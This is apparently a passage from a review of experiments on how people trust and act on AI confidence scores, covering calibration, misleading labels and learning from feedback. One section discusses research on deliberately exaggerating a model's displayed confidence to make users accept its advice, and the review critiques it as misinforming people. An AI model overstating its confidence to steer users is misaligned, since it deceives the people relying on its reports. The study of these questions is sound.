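The limitation group trusted the model more, averaging 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 in the group without examples. The difference remained significant after the researchers adjusted for factors such as participants' general tendency to trust AI (p = .027). The limitation group also scored higher on a longer questionnaire after the task, but that difference was no longer significant after the same adjustment.

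The limitation group trusted the system more than the group without examples, but it had seen both examples and a warning, so this comparison cannot show whether admitting weaknesses raised trust. The fairest comparison is with the group that saw the same mix of examples and no warning. That group's average was 0.71, and the difference of 0.02 was not significant (p = .42). The limitation group's extra trust over the group without examples may have come mostly from seeing how the panel worked.

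The warning that a slight blur can change a cancer prediction did not reduce trust, although participants had noticed it. The limitation group scored higher than the others on questions checking whether they had taken in the message (3.99 against 3.40 on a five-point scale). Perhaps participants already assumed such a model would be fragile, or thought the photographs in front of them were clear enough.

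The limitation group's extra trust was not clearly excessive, because average trust in all five groups was statistically indistinguishable from the model's accuracy on the lesions they had seen. Ventura and colleagues had expected exposing limitations to bring trust closest to the model's performance, but they found only partial support for this. The limitation group differed significantly from the group without examples in three of the six comparisons between case-by-case trust and a measure of performance.

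Participants also barely distinguished their trust in a prediction from their estimate of its accuracy (a correlation of 0.87), although only the estimate could earn them a bonus. Because they never had to accept or reject a prediction, the study cannot show whether the warning would have changed their decisions when the model was wrong.

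## Logic puzzles and other tests of misleading confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles and decide whether to accept advice whose stated confidence was often misleading. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the confidence label suited the advice, and by 2 points where it did not. This is good evidence that people act on confidence labels, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that well-calibrated confidence improves decisions.

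### Twenty puzzles with scripted advice

The puzzles were so hard that people in a pilot study got only about 26% right, when guessing among the five possible answers would get 20%. Participants first answered a puzzle alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 4. They then saw the puzzle again with a suggested answer and a phrase describing the system as highly, moderately or slightly confident. They could change their answer and their confidence rating, and they rated how useful the advice was.

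The researchers scripted the advice instead of using a real AI, and made it right on 10 of the 20 puzzles. Every participant saw the same advice and confidence labels in the same order. On eight puzzles, right advice was labelled high confidence or wrong advice low confidence. On seven, the labels were reversed. The remaining five were labelled medium confidence to make the system more believable.

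| Measure | Label fits the advice (8 puzzles) | Label does not fit (7 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy after advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Automation bias | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Conservatism bias | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Usefulness rating (1–4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

Automation bias concerns people who start with the right answer and then receive wrong advice. The measure divides how often they end up wrong by how often they stay right. A value of 0.46 means that about one person was misled for every two who kept the right answer, and 0.14 means about one for every seven.

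Conservatism bias is the opposite mistake, keeping a wrong answer after receiving right advice. The measure compares people who do this with those who start wrong but end up right. The value of 6.29 means that most people ignored right answers with a low-confidence label. It does not mean that exactly six people stayed wrong for each one who accepted the advice, because the formula uses odds instead of counts, which exaggerates large imbalances.

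Appropriate reliance is the share of decisions that fall into one of four groups:

- The advice was wrong and the final answer was right.
- The advice was right and corrected a wrong first answer.
- The advice and both of the person's answers were right, and her confidence rose.
- The advice and both of her answers were wrong, and her confidence fell.

This measure depends partly on skill at puzzles. Someone who rightly rejects wrong advice but can't find the right answer gets no credit. Someone who was already totally confident in a right answer gets none either, because her rating can't go higher. A score of 0.47 therefore does not mean that people relied on the advice badly in the other 53% of cases.

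### What the gap measures

Fregosi and colleagues call a case "calibrated" when confidence is high on a right answer or low on a wrong one, but calibration is a property of many outputs together. A well-calibrated model that reports 90% confidence is still wrong one time in ten, and this study would count each of those errors as miscalibrated. The property they describe is closer to discrimination, also called metacognitive sensitivity, and they themselves liken their miscalibrated scores to poor metacognitive sensitivity.

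The comparison could also have been unfair. If the advice had been mostly right in the fitting cases and mostly wrong in the others, accuracy would have risen more in the fitting cases even if nobody had read the labels. Suppose someone who is right 26% of the time alone accepts a random half of the advice. Her accuracy would change by half the difference between the advice's accuracy and her own. It would rise by about 31 percentage points if the advice were right on seven of eight puzzles, and fall by about 6 if it were right on one of seven.

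The paper does not state how the right and wrong advice was divided, but the usefulness ratings make it possible to work out the important part. They averaged 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. These averages cover the same 15 puzzles as the averages for fitting and misfitting labels, so if *k* puzzles had a high-confidence label,

$$8(2.21) + 7(2.09) = 2.48k + 1.87(15 - k)$$

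which gives *k* ≈ 7. Let *r* be the number of fitting puzzles with right advice. They all had high-confidence labels, so the other 7 − *r* high-confidence labels went with wrong advice in the misfitting set. That leaves 7 − (7 − *r*) = *r* misfitting puzzles with right advice. Both sets therefore had the same number of right suggestions, and since the misfitting set was smaller, its advice was slightly more accurate. An uneven split does not explain the gap.

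A more serious problem is that the confidence labels carried almost no information about whether to accept the advice. High-confidence advice was right on *r* of 7 puzzles and low-confidence advice on *r* of 8. The advice was right on ten puzzles in total, and only five puzzles had medium confidence, so *r* must be 3, 4 or 5. If *r* was 4, high-confidence advice was right 57% of the time and low-confidence advice 50%.

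Every participant worked with a system whose confidence labels were nearly useless, and the researchers compared cases where the label happened to fit with cases where it did not. Anyone who pays attention to such labels will do better when they fit. The 18-point gap shows how strongly people responded to the labels, but it does not measure how much better they would do with a better-calibrated system.

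The bias measures reflect this too. Wrong advice always had low confidence when its label fit and high confidence when it didn't. Comparing 0.14 with 0.46 is therefore the same as comparing low with high confidence, and the paper reports identical figures for both comparisons.

Low confidence in right answers seems to have reduced participants' accuracy more than high confidence in wrong ones. Few participants knew the answer to begin with, so wrong advice could rarely turn a right answer into a wrong one. If they started with the pilot's 26% accuracy and *r* was 4, the published odds imply that about 15 of the 18 points were lost because low-confidence labels led people to reject right answers.

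Every piece of advice had a label, so the experiment cannot show whether having labels was better than having none. Across the 15 puzzles with high or low confidence, accuracy rose by an average of about 12 points. Under the same assumptions, participants would have reached about 38% accuracy, compared with 53% if they had accepted every suggestion. Without these labels, they might have done better, or they might have distrusted the advice even more.

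The puzzles could also explain some of the gap. Each puzzle always came with the same advice and label, so researchers cannot separate the effect of the label from that of the puzzle. People may recognise the right answer to one puzzle as soon as they see it but still doubt the answer to another after reading the solution. The 95% confidence interval for the gain with fitting labels, 18 to 23 points, is narrow because many people took part, but a different set of 15 puzzles could have given a different result. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem and recommend random ordering and probabilistic calibration in future studies.

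### Do people notice, and does it help to tell them?

Participants found advice slightly more useful when its confidence label was accurate (p = .002). Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants sensed when the label was inaccurate but couldn't say what was wrong. People in two other online experiments were asked directly whether an AI's confidence was too high, too low or about right, and they were poor at telling.

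Participants had to decide whether a photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People working alone were right 65% of the time, and the scripted AI was right 70% of the time. The AI's average confidence was 60% for one group of participants, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with individual scores up to 15 points above or below the average. Unlike in the puzzle study, each person used a system with a consistent bias. But the study varied only whether average confidence matched accuracy, so a "well-calibrated" score could still have been a poor guide to particular photographs.

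In the first experiment, participants practiced on ten photographs without learning the right answers. They mostly assumed that the AI's confidence was accurate. The group with the overconfident AI accepted more wrong advice, and the group with the underconfident AI rejected more right advice. Both gained less from the AI than the group shown accurate confidence.

In the second experiment, participants read whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They also learned the right answer after each practice photograph, and their own and the AI's accuracy at the end. Most could now recognise miscalibration, but the gains in accuracy with the two miscalibrated AIs did not differ significantly from those in the first experiment. Over the next 30 photographs, accuracy rose by 12.5 points with the well-calibrated AI, 8.0 with the overconfident one and 7.0 with the underconfident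 one.

Participants who knew that the AI's confidence was miscalibrated became more suspicious of the AI as a whole. An ideal user would only have corrected the confidence, for example by subtracting 10 points if it was 10 points too high. These participants rated the AI's predictions as less trustworthy than people with the well-calibrated AI rated theirs, although both AIs were equally accurate. Those warned of overconfidence accepted less wrong advice than people without the warning, but they also rejected more right advice, and the two changes roughly cancelled out.

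The second experiment combined a warning, feedback on each answer and overall accuracy figures, so it cannot show which of them caused the suspicion. The warning may have been too vague to use. It illustrated "overconfident" with an AI that claims 90% confidence and is right 70% of the time, but did not give the size of the error for the AI in the experiment. Participants who took the example literally would have subtracted 20 points from the AI's stated confidence, when the right correction was 10.

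The group with the well-calibrated AI did unusually well. If they started near the 65% average, they ended near 78%, above the AI's own 70%. In contrast, the crowd workers who guessed incomes in Zhang and colleagues' study did worse than their model. People may know more about American cities than about strangers' incomes, which would give them knowledge the AI lacks.

### Cats and dogs with coloured borders

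A model's confidence can help people when it directs their attention. In *Exploring User Evaluations of Machine Learning Models*, Meyers, Murry and colleagues analysed written comments from 130 crowd workers who checked a model's labels on photographs of cats and dogs. Each of the ten rounds lasted 15 seconds and had 15 photographs, about three of which the model had mislabelled. Workers started with a $10 bonus and lost 25 cents for each wrong label that remained, so accepting every label would have cost them about $7.50.

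A green border marked confidence of 80% or more, and a yellow border marked lower confidence. Half of the conditions used a standard neural network, which has high confidence even when it is wrong. The other half used a network also trained on unfamiliar images, so that its confidence would fall when it was likely to be wrong. Workers with the second model could concentrate on the photographs with yellow borders. Many of the first model's errors had green borders, so workers using it had to check all 15 photographs to be safe, and each check took one second.

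The workers' comments fit this account. Those with the calibrated model mentioned the colours or confidence levels in their strategies about 1.8 times as often as the others. They also wrote far more often that the model was accurate when it was confident. Meyers and colleagues report "430% more", but their cutoffs suggest they mean 4.3 times as often. One worker reported losing money until deciding to focus on the images with yellow borders.

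Workers with the calibrated model also mentioned trusting it about three times as often as the other group did, and distrusting it about half as often. This is one of the few signs in these studies that better confidence scores raise trust itself. But the two groups were about equally likely to describe their model as highly accurate, and about equally likely to describe it as inaccurate.

These ratios are rough. The paper does not give the underlying counts, so "three times as often" could mean three comments against one. The researchers reported every difference above 30% and tested none for statistical significance. One worker could also contribute several comments to the same theme. For performance, Meyers and colleagues refer to a companion analysis, in which workers did the task better with the calibrated model. Both groups saw coloured borders, so here too the comparison is between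 good and bad confidence displays.

Workers received feedback after every round, which may be why they noticed the difference between the models when the city-photograph participants did not. The difference was also easier to see. A wrong label with a green border stands out when the animal is obviously a dog, but a 10-point bias in a percentage is very hard to notice in a short series of cases.

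### Better calibration with no change in behaviour

*Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) tested calibration more directly, by correcting a real model's probabilities while leaving its predictions almost unchanged. In one task, 150 people saw a neural network's estimate of the chance of rain and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played bank loan officers. They rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the estimated chance of repayment and could revise their rating. Each person handled 20 cases, learned the outcome of each and rated their trust in the model from 1 to 7.

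The researchers corrected the model's probabilities with isotonic regression, which fits a curve from those probabilities to the observed frequencies. The expected calibration error fell from 8.9 points to 0.8 in the rain task and from 6.4 to 0.6 in the loan task, while accuracy stayed at about 80% in both. The curve never falls, so it cannot reverse the model's ranking of any two cases, and the model's discrimination changed little.

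People trusted the calibrated and uncalibrated models about equally. They also acted on them in about the same way, judging by the correlation between the model's probabilities and each person's ratings. This is unsurprising, because an average error of nine points amounts to about two outcomes in 20, which a participant could hardly distinguish from luck. With only 30 or 35 people per version, the experiments could also have missed a modest effect.

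A different correction did change behaviour. It drew on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people choose under risk, which puts the tendency to misjudge high and low probabilities into a formula. If *p* is the stated probability, its weight in a person's decision is

$$w(p) = \frac{p^{\gamma}}{\left(p^{\gamma} + (1-p)^{\gamma}\right)^{1/\gamma}}$$

Nizri and colleagues set *γ* to 0.71, an estimate from an earlier survey of Americans. At that value, people treat a stated 90% like 79% and a stated 10% like 17%. To convey 79%, a display should therefore show about 90%. The researchers made the calibrated probabilities more extreme by applying an approximate inverse of the formula.

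In both tasks, people's actions followed these exaggerated probabilities significantly more closely than the ordinary calibrated ones. Their trust ratings did not change, which is another case where behaviour and questionnaire answers did not change together.

But a closer correlation does not prove that people made better decisions. The loan task paid bonuses for good decisions, but the paper reports only the average bonus across all versions, 31 cents. Exaggeration can also raise a correlation by itself. If people's responses to a number vary somewhat at random, they will track widely spread numbers more closely than bunched ones, even if people are no more sensitive to each point of difference.

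### Overstating confidence on purpose

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, found that exaggerating a model's confidence made people's answers more accurate in their experiments. They argue that people often give good advice too little weight, and that a more confident display can compensate for this.

The study began with thousands of responses to four kinds of question: which period a painting came from, which American city a photograph showed, whether a comment was sarcastic, and whether a person had a high income. Each question had two possible answers. Participants marked their answer and confidence on a slider, saw the advice marked on the same scale, and could then move their own marker. The "AI" advice was the average response of an earlier group of people. Participants knew that it was right about 80% of the time, but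 did not find out whether it was right on particular questions.

People moved the slider in only about half of the cases. Their accuracy rose from between 64% and 73% without advice to between 74% and 77% with it. They would have done better on every task by simply adopting the advice.

Vodrahalli and colleagues used these responses to build a two-part model of how people take advice. One part predicts whether someone will respond to it at all, and the other predicts how far they will move. They then searched for the way of exaggerating confidence that would lead the simulated people to the best final answers. For an answer with true confidence *p* above 50%, the display shows

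$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\alpha A + \beta)}}, \qquad A = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, the display shows the original confidence. Raising *β* increases the lowest confidence the display can show. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 1, for example, 60% becomes 80%, and 80% becomes 92%. The recommended answer never changes, and more confident advice still looks more confident. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave participants a version with a large *β*, because the simulated people tended to ignore advice below a certain confidence.

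They tested it on 50 new people per task in the United States, who were randomly assigned to see the original or the exaggerated confidence. People's accuracy improved more with the exaggerated confidence on nearly all tasks. They repeated the painting and city tasks with people in the United Kingdom, where exaggeration raised final accuracy by 8.5 points on paintings and 1.7 points on cities. With both countries combined, the improvement was significant (p = .009).

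A badly calibrated display can still show people which advice is better, so this result doesn't contradict the puzzle study, in which misleading confidence did harm. The exaggeration kept the advice in its original order of confidence, while the misleading puzzle labels ranked wrong answers above right ones.

The city-photograph experiments are harder to reconcile with this result, because an overconfident AI reduced the benefit of advice in them. This was probably because the AI was only five percentage points more accurate than people working alone. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' final experiments, the advice was right on 90% of paintings, compared with 64% for people alone, and on 78% of the sarcasm and income questions, compared with 70% to 73%. Exaggerating the AI's confidence helped more on the tasks where the advice was more accurate. The method therefore seems to work only when the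 advice is much more accurate than its users, as the algebra of the income study would predict.

This condition limits where the method could be useful. It would push experts towards the model's mistakes in cases where they are more accurate than the model. Vodrahalli and colleagues did not test experts or study people over long periods. Someone who used the display for months might notice that "92%" advice was wrong one time in five and begin to discount every figure.

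The method also misinforms people. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their AI "can mislead the user" and write that they are not proposing it for practical use. *Worse AI Counterintuitively Enhances Human Decision Making and Performance*, an article from Stanford's AI institute (HAI), is less cautious about the finding. In it, Zou describes AI that "seems quite confident in its predictions" as more beneficial for the user.

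False confidence matters most when people need a probability because one mistake would be worse than another. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may move it indoors even if the chance of rain is below 50%. Suppose the true chance of a dry day is 70%, and the couple will move indoors if the risk of rain is above 20%. With *α* and *β* both at 1, the display shows an 86% chance of a dry day, so the couple sees a 14% risk of rain instead of 30% and stays outdoors. Both figures predict a dry day, but the true one would have led the couple to move indoors.

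A defender could reply that a literal 70% also misinforms people if they treat it as something lower. On this view, a display is honest if it leaves people with the right belief. This argument supports Nizri and colleagues' correction, which aims to make the perceived probability match the true one, better than it supports a display designed to raise accuracy by whatever means. But the correction relies on a population average. It would give a false belief to anyone who reads percentages accurately, or who copies the figure into a cost calculation. A developer who profits when people accept its system's advice would also have a reason to exaggerate the confidence beyond what helps users.

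Fregosi and colleagues accept that exaggeration may work as a nudge in simple settings, but warn that it could increase both automation bias and conservatism bias when the stakes are high. Their evidence supports the concern about automation bias, because people more often abandoned right answers when wrong advice was shown with high confidence. There is less support for the concern about conservatism bias, which was lowest for high-confidence advice.

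### Fitting the score to the user's own confidence

Another proposal is to adjust a model's confidence to what the user already believes, without exaggerating it. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* gives an exact definition of the human-alignment mentioned earlier. Let *h* be the person's confidence that an event will happen, before seeing the AI's, and *b* the AI's confidence that it will. The two are perfectly aligned if the true chance never falls when either *h* or *b* rises and the other does not fall:

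$$P(Y=1 \mid h, b) \le P(Y=1 \mid h', b') \quad \text{whenever } h \le h' \text{ and } b \le b'$$

A calibrated model can fail this test. Suppose a model estimates each patient's chance of having an illness, and a doctor has already examined the patient and formed her own opinion. The table shows invented figures for 400 patients, half scored at 60% and half at 80%.

| Doctor's opinion | AI confidence 60% | AI confidence 80% |
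|---|---|---|
| Doubtful | 55 of 100 ill (55%) | 15 of 50 ill (30%) |
| Fairly sure of illness | 65 of 100 ill (65%) | 145 of 150 ill (97%) |

The model is perfectly calibrated, since 120 of the 200 patients it scores at 60% are ill, as are 160 of the 200 it scores at 80%. But when the doctor is doubtful, patients with the higher score are less likely to be ill. This could happen if old scars look like the illness on a scan. A scar raises the model's score, but the doctor doubts that the patient is ill because he or she knows about the patient's earlier operation.

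If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best policy is to treat everyone except the patients whom the doctor doubts and the model scores at 80%. This gives 55 + 65 + 35 + 145 = 300 correct decisions. A sensible doctor would never arrive at that policy from the scores alone, because it means treating the patients she doubts at 60% but not at 80%. If she takes a higher score as a stronger reason to treat, her best policy is to treat only the patients she is fairly sure about, which gives 290 correct decisions.

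A designer could solve the problem by asking for the doctor's opinion first and calculating the score separately for each opinion. Doubtful patients would then have scores of 55% or 30%, and the others 65% or 97%. A higher score would always mean that illness was more likely, and the doctor could make all 300 correct decisions by treating patients with scores above 50%.

Alignment also reduces how much a person has to learn. Without it, someone with four levels of confidence who uses an AI with 100 possible scores may have to learn the best decision for each of 400 combinations. With perfect alignment, she needs to learn only four cutoffs, one for each level of her own confidence. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* expresses this as regret, the total benefit lost over *T* decisions compared with always following the best policy. If there are *H* levels of human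 confidence and *B* levels of AI confidence, worst-case regret grows at least as fast as √(*HBT*) without alignment. With perfect alignment, a suitable learning method can keep it to the order of √(*HT* log *T*), which does not depend on *B*.

The designer would have to record people's confidence before they see the AI's, because seeing it may change their own. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which people's self-confidence moved towards the confidence the AI displayed. This is alignment in a different sense, and it could undermine the proposal. In the example, the doctor's doubt about patients with scars adds information to the model's score. If seeing a score of 80% makes her fairly sure about those patients, her confidence no longer distinguishes them from the rest.

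## What users learn from seeing a model succeed and fail

Most participants who saw misleading confidence scores had only a few dozen cases to notice the problem. A person who uses a model for longer can compare its record with the confidence scores it shows. In experiments, people gave even a short record a lot of weight, and most learned to correct for distorted scores when they saw the right answer after every case. Many real users rarely see the right answers, so they have much less to learn from.

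### Stated accuracy and twenty observed cases

*Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) describes three experiments on how people weigh a model's stated accuracy against its observed performance. Crowd workers read profiles of participants in real speed-dating events and predicted whether each participant wanted to see their date again. Each profile included the participant's age, what they valued in a partner and how they rated the date. The workers then saw a model's prediction and could change their own.

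In the first experiment, 1,994 workers each judged 40 profiles. Some read that the model had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large dataset, and the others read no figure. All of them saw the same predictions. After 20 profiles, a screen showed each worker her own accuracy and the model's, which was always 80%. Workers did not find out which predictions had been wrong.

Before the feedback, the model's stated accuracy clearly affected how often workers switched to its prediction when they disagreed with it. Stated accuracy accounted for 6.1% of the variation between workers in how often they switched, and the main difference was between those who had read 90% or 95% and everyone else. After the feedback, it accounted for 1.4%. Its share of the variation in self-reported trust fell from 4.9% to 0.8%. Paying some workers 10 cents for each correct prediction made no significant difference,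 although nobody could earn more than $4 this way.

Twenty cases are weak evidence about a model's accuracy. A model that is right 90% of the time will get 16 or fewer right in about 13% of batches of 20, so an observed 80% hardly contradicts a stated 90%. Yin and colleagues had tested their models on 500 records. If the new cases resemble those records, the best estimate for the "90%" model pools the two results:

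$$\frac{450 + 16}{500 + 20} \approx 89.6\%$$

Workers could not do this calculation, because they knew only that the dataset was large. They may also have doubted that it resembled the profiles in front of them. If the dataset does not resemble them, the twenty cases are the better guide. Yin and colleagues accept that paying attention to experience is therefore useful, but warn that a few early mistakes could lead people to distrust an accurate model.

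The second experiment, with 757 workers, used more extreme records. The model was right on either 55% or 100% of the first 20 profiles, and its stated accuracy was either 60% or 90%. Workers still relied more on the model with the higher stated accuracy after a perfect record, but stated accuracy made no significant difference to switching after a 55% record (p = .52). It is reasonable to disregard a claim of 90% after a 55% record, because a model that was 90% accurate would do that badly in fewer than one in 10,000 batches of 20 profiles.

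In the third experiment, 1,042 workers saw the model perform better or worse in the first half, then all saw the same predictions in the second. Those who had seen it do better switched to its predictions more often, whether its stated accuracy was 50% or 90%. Stated accuracy also had an effect, even after the model had performed poorly, perhaps because the gap between 50% and 90% was wider than the gap in the second experiment.

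Workers seem to have compared the model's record with their own more than with its stated accuracy. In the first experiment, all ten groups agreed with the model more often after the feedback, including those who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then saw that it was 80% accurate. If these groups had been checking the stated accuracy, they would have been expected to rely on the model less. Only 68 of the 1,994 workers had been at least as accurate as the model, so the feedback gave nearly everyone a reason to follow it.

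This analysis was exploratory, and the pattern did not hold for workers who were told the model was 90% accurate but saw it score 55%. They did not significantly increase their reliance on it, even when their own accuracy was below 55%. Still, people are right to compare the model's record with their own because, as in the income study, the gain from following a model equals its accuracy minus the person's own. Yin and colleagues suggest that designers ask people to make some predictions themselves before using a model, so they know how good they are at the task.

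### Adding a confidence score to the record

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with a confidence score beside each prediction. They randomly assigned 1,224 crowd workers to eight groups. The groups differed in the model's stated accuracy (60% or 90%), its observed accuracy on the first 20 profiles (55% or 95%), and the range of its confidence scores (50% to 80% or 80% to 100%). After each profile, workers also estimated how likely the model's prediction was to be right. Again, they learned only the totals, after 20 profiles.

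The table shows how much each kind of information affected workers in the second half, when every group saw the same predictions. The differences are in standard deviations, each with a margin of error of about 0.12.

| Comparison | Belief that a prediction is right | Switching to the model | Self-reported trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| High or low confidence scores | 0.56 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Stated accuracy 90% or 60% | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
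| Observed accuracy 95% or 55% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.77 |

Confidence scores had the largest effect on what workers believed about a prediction, but almost no effect on whether they followed it. Observed accuracy had the largest effect on whether they followed the model and how much they trusted it. Even before workers received feedback, higher confidence scores clearly raised only belief, by about 7 percentage points among workers whose model was right 55% of the time.

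Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that workers treated accuracy as a fact and confidence as an estimate. Workers may also have had a threshold for switching to the model's answer. If someone switches only when she thinks the model has at least a 70% chance of being right, raising her estimate from 55% to 62% won't change her answer. Or the belief ratings may have exaggerated the effect of confidence. Workers rated their belief on the same 0-to-1 scale as the confidence score they had just seen, so some may have started from that score and adjusted it slightly.

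The result doesn't necessarily contradict Zhang and colleagues' finding that people switched more often when the model was more confident, because the two experiments made different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compared high- and low-confidence cases seen by the same person, while Rechkemmer and Yin compared people who saw only low scores with people who saw only high ones. Rechkemmer and Yin's workers could have followed the model more often on the higher scores they saw without affecting the averages in the table.

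Workers were also sensible to ignore the general level of the scores here. A model with scores between 50% and 80% might be right 95% of the time, and one with scores above 80% might be right 55% of the time. In the second half, the model was right on 80% of profiles whatever its confidence, so workers who saw higher scores had no more reason to follow it than those who saw lower ones.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) summarises the experiment as showing that confidence influences beliefs, while observed accuracy has a stronger effect on acceptance. The data support this summary, but give less support to the further suggestion that feedback can matter more than confidence "even when that confidence is accurate". Three of the four models' confidence scores correlated only weakly with whether their predictions were right (0.18 to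 0.28), and none of those three correlations was statistically significant.

### Information about a model, but no record

People who see no record of a model's successes and failures have only the information its developer provides. In *Misplaced Trust*, Suresh, Lao and Liccardi (2020) tested whether such information helps. They asked 175 adults to tell apart similar animals, such as leopards and jaguars, and to pick the photograph with the larger crowd. Each person answered some questions alone, some with a model's recommendation, and some with the recommendation and four short videos. The videos covered the model's design, its training data, its accuracy on similar questions, and its output for the current question. That output was a probability for each animal or a head count for each crowd.

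| Task | Correct without a recommendation | Correct with a right recommendation | Correct with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 59% | 91% | 22% |
| Crowds | 72% | 90% | 35% |

The videos did not help people reject wrong recommendations. When everyone had to watch them, agreement with the model rose by 4 percentage points on animals, which was not significant, and by 8 points on crowds (p = .007). People who watched the video about the model's output followed both right and wrong recommendations more often. This increase was not significant for wrong recommendations that came with a warning sign, such as very low probabilities for both animals or a blurry photograph, but the video did not make people more cautious about these either.

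People were more likely to reject wrong recommendations that came with a warning sign. For animals, the sign was a pair of very low and nearly equal probabilities. People rejected 28% of the wrong recommendations with this sign, 15% of the other wrong ones and 9% of the right ones. But these figures include answers from people who had not watched the video that showed the probabilities, so they are not evidence that anyone used the probabilities. People who did well on a mathematics and logic test seemed to use the animal probabilities better, but the difference was significant in only one of the expertise groups.

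The experiment makes following the model look worse than it would usually be. Suresh and colleagues chose questions so that half of the recommendations were wrong, but the models were right on 72% to 93% of ordinary test questions, and the accuracy video gave figures in this range. Someone who believed the figure had good reason to follow the advice. On the crowd task, a right recommendation raised accuracy by 18 points and a wrong one lowered it by 36. If *p* is the share of right recommendations, the average change is

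$$18p - 36(1-p)$$

This is a loss of 9 points at *p* = 0.5, the value in the experiment, but a gain of about 7 points at *p* = 0.8. The study gives stronger evidence that information about a model does not make people selective in following it than that following it harms them.

The participants in Suresh and colleagues' study also could not discover that this set of questions was unusual, because they got no feedback on the model's performance. The researchers withheld it deliberately, since in practice such feedback rarely comes at once, if it comes at all. The workers in Yin and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, saw a summary that could correct a misleading accuracy figure.

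### Fifty cases with the answer after each

A summary of 20 cases can correct someone's view of a model's overall accuracy, but people need the outcome of each case to know whether the model's confident answers were right more often than its unconfident ones. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave people these outcomes and tested whether they could learn what a confidence score meant.

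The experimenters recruited 200 people online. In each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence to the nearest 10%. They judged whether the answer was correct and found out immediately. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, and the experimenters had scripted the AI to be "right" half the time. Looking at the dots therefore couldn't help, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right.

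Each participant worked with one of four versions of the AI. The table gives each version's typical confidence in its right and wrong answers, and how often participants judged those answers correctly.

| Version | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Judgements correct, first 10 trials | Judgements correct, last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
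| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

Participants learned to correct for the AI's overconfidence or underconfidence well enough to end up about as accurate as those who used the standard version. In the first ten trials with the overconfident AI, they accepted 62% of its wrong answers. In the last ten, they accepted 19% of its wrong answers and 92% of its right ones, so they had learned to tell them apart rather than just trust the AI less.

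In the city-photograph experiments, by contrast, people who knew that an AI's confidence was too high became suspicious of both its right and wrong advice. Li and Steyvers' participants saw the answers to five times as many cases and had a much clearer pattern to find.

### How one mistake changes the meaning of a score

Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a mathematical model. In it, *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is its perceived accuracy, the probability the participant gives that the AI is right. The model relates the log-odds of *c* to the log-odds of *v*. The log-odds of a probability *p* are logit(*p*) = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), which is 0 at 50%, about 2.2 at 90% and about −2.2 at 10%.

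$$\operatorname{logit}(v) = b + w\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

The number *b* is the participant's baseline trust. With a higher *b*, she thinks the AI is more likely to be right at every level of confidence. The number *w* is her sensitivity to the AI's confidence. If *w* is 0, she ignores the score, and if it is negative, she takes high confidence as a sign of error. A participant who takes every score at face value has *b* = 0 and *w* = 1.

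The estimated starting values were *b* = 0.60 and *w* = 0.69. At 50% confidence, logit(*c*) is 0, so logit(*v*) is 0.60 and *v* is about 65%. At 90%, logit(*v*) is 0.60 + 0.69 × 2.2 ≈ 2.12, and *v* is about 89%. So the average participant initially took 90% confidence almost literally but thought an AI with 50% confidence was more likely right than wrong.

After each answer, she compares what happened with what she expected. Let *g* be 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. The prediction error is *g* − *v*, and both numbers change in proportion to it:

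$$b \leftarrow b + \alpha_b\,(g - v), \qquad w \leftarrow w + \alpha_w\,(g - v)\,\operatorname{logit}(c)$$

The learning rates *α<sub>b</sub>* and *α<sub>w</sub>* determine how fast she changes her mind. Suppose, for illustration, that both are 0.18 and the AI gives a wrong answer at 90% confidence. The prediction error is 0 − 0.89 = −0.89. Baseline trust falls by 0.18 × 0.89 = 0.16, to about 0.44. Sensitivity falls by 0.18 × 0.89 × 2.2 = 0.35, to about 0.34. The next time she sees 90%, logit(*v*) is 0.44 + 0.34 × 2.2, so she gives the AI about a 76.5% chance of being right.

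| Latest outcome | *b* | *w* | Perceived accuracy at 50% confidence | Perceived accuracy at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 0.60 | 0.69 | 65% | 89% |
| Right at 90% | 0.62 | 0.73 | 65% | 90% |
| Wrong at 90% | 0.44 | 0.34 | 61% | 76.5% |
| Wrong at 50% | 0.48 | 0.69 | 62% | 88% |

One confident mistake lowers the accuracy the user perceives at 90% confidence by about 13 points, while a confident success raises it by only 1 point, because she expected the model to be right. At this learning rate, she would need six right answers in a row at 90% confidence to return to her starting point. A mistake at 50% confidence has little effect on how she interprets 90%, because logit(*c*) is 0 and *w* does not change. A mistake at 10% confidence raises *w*, since it is evidence that low confidence goes with errors.

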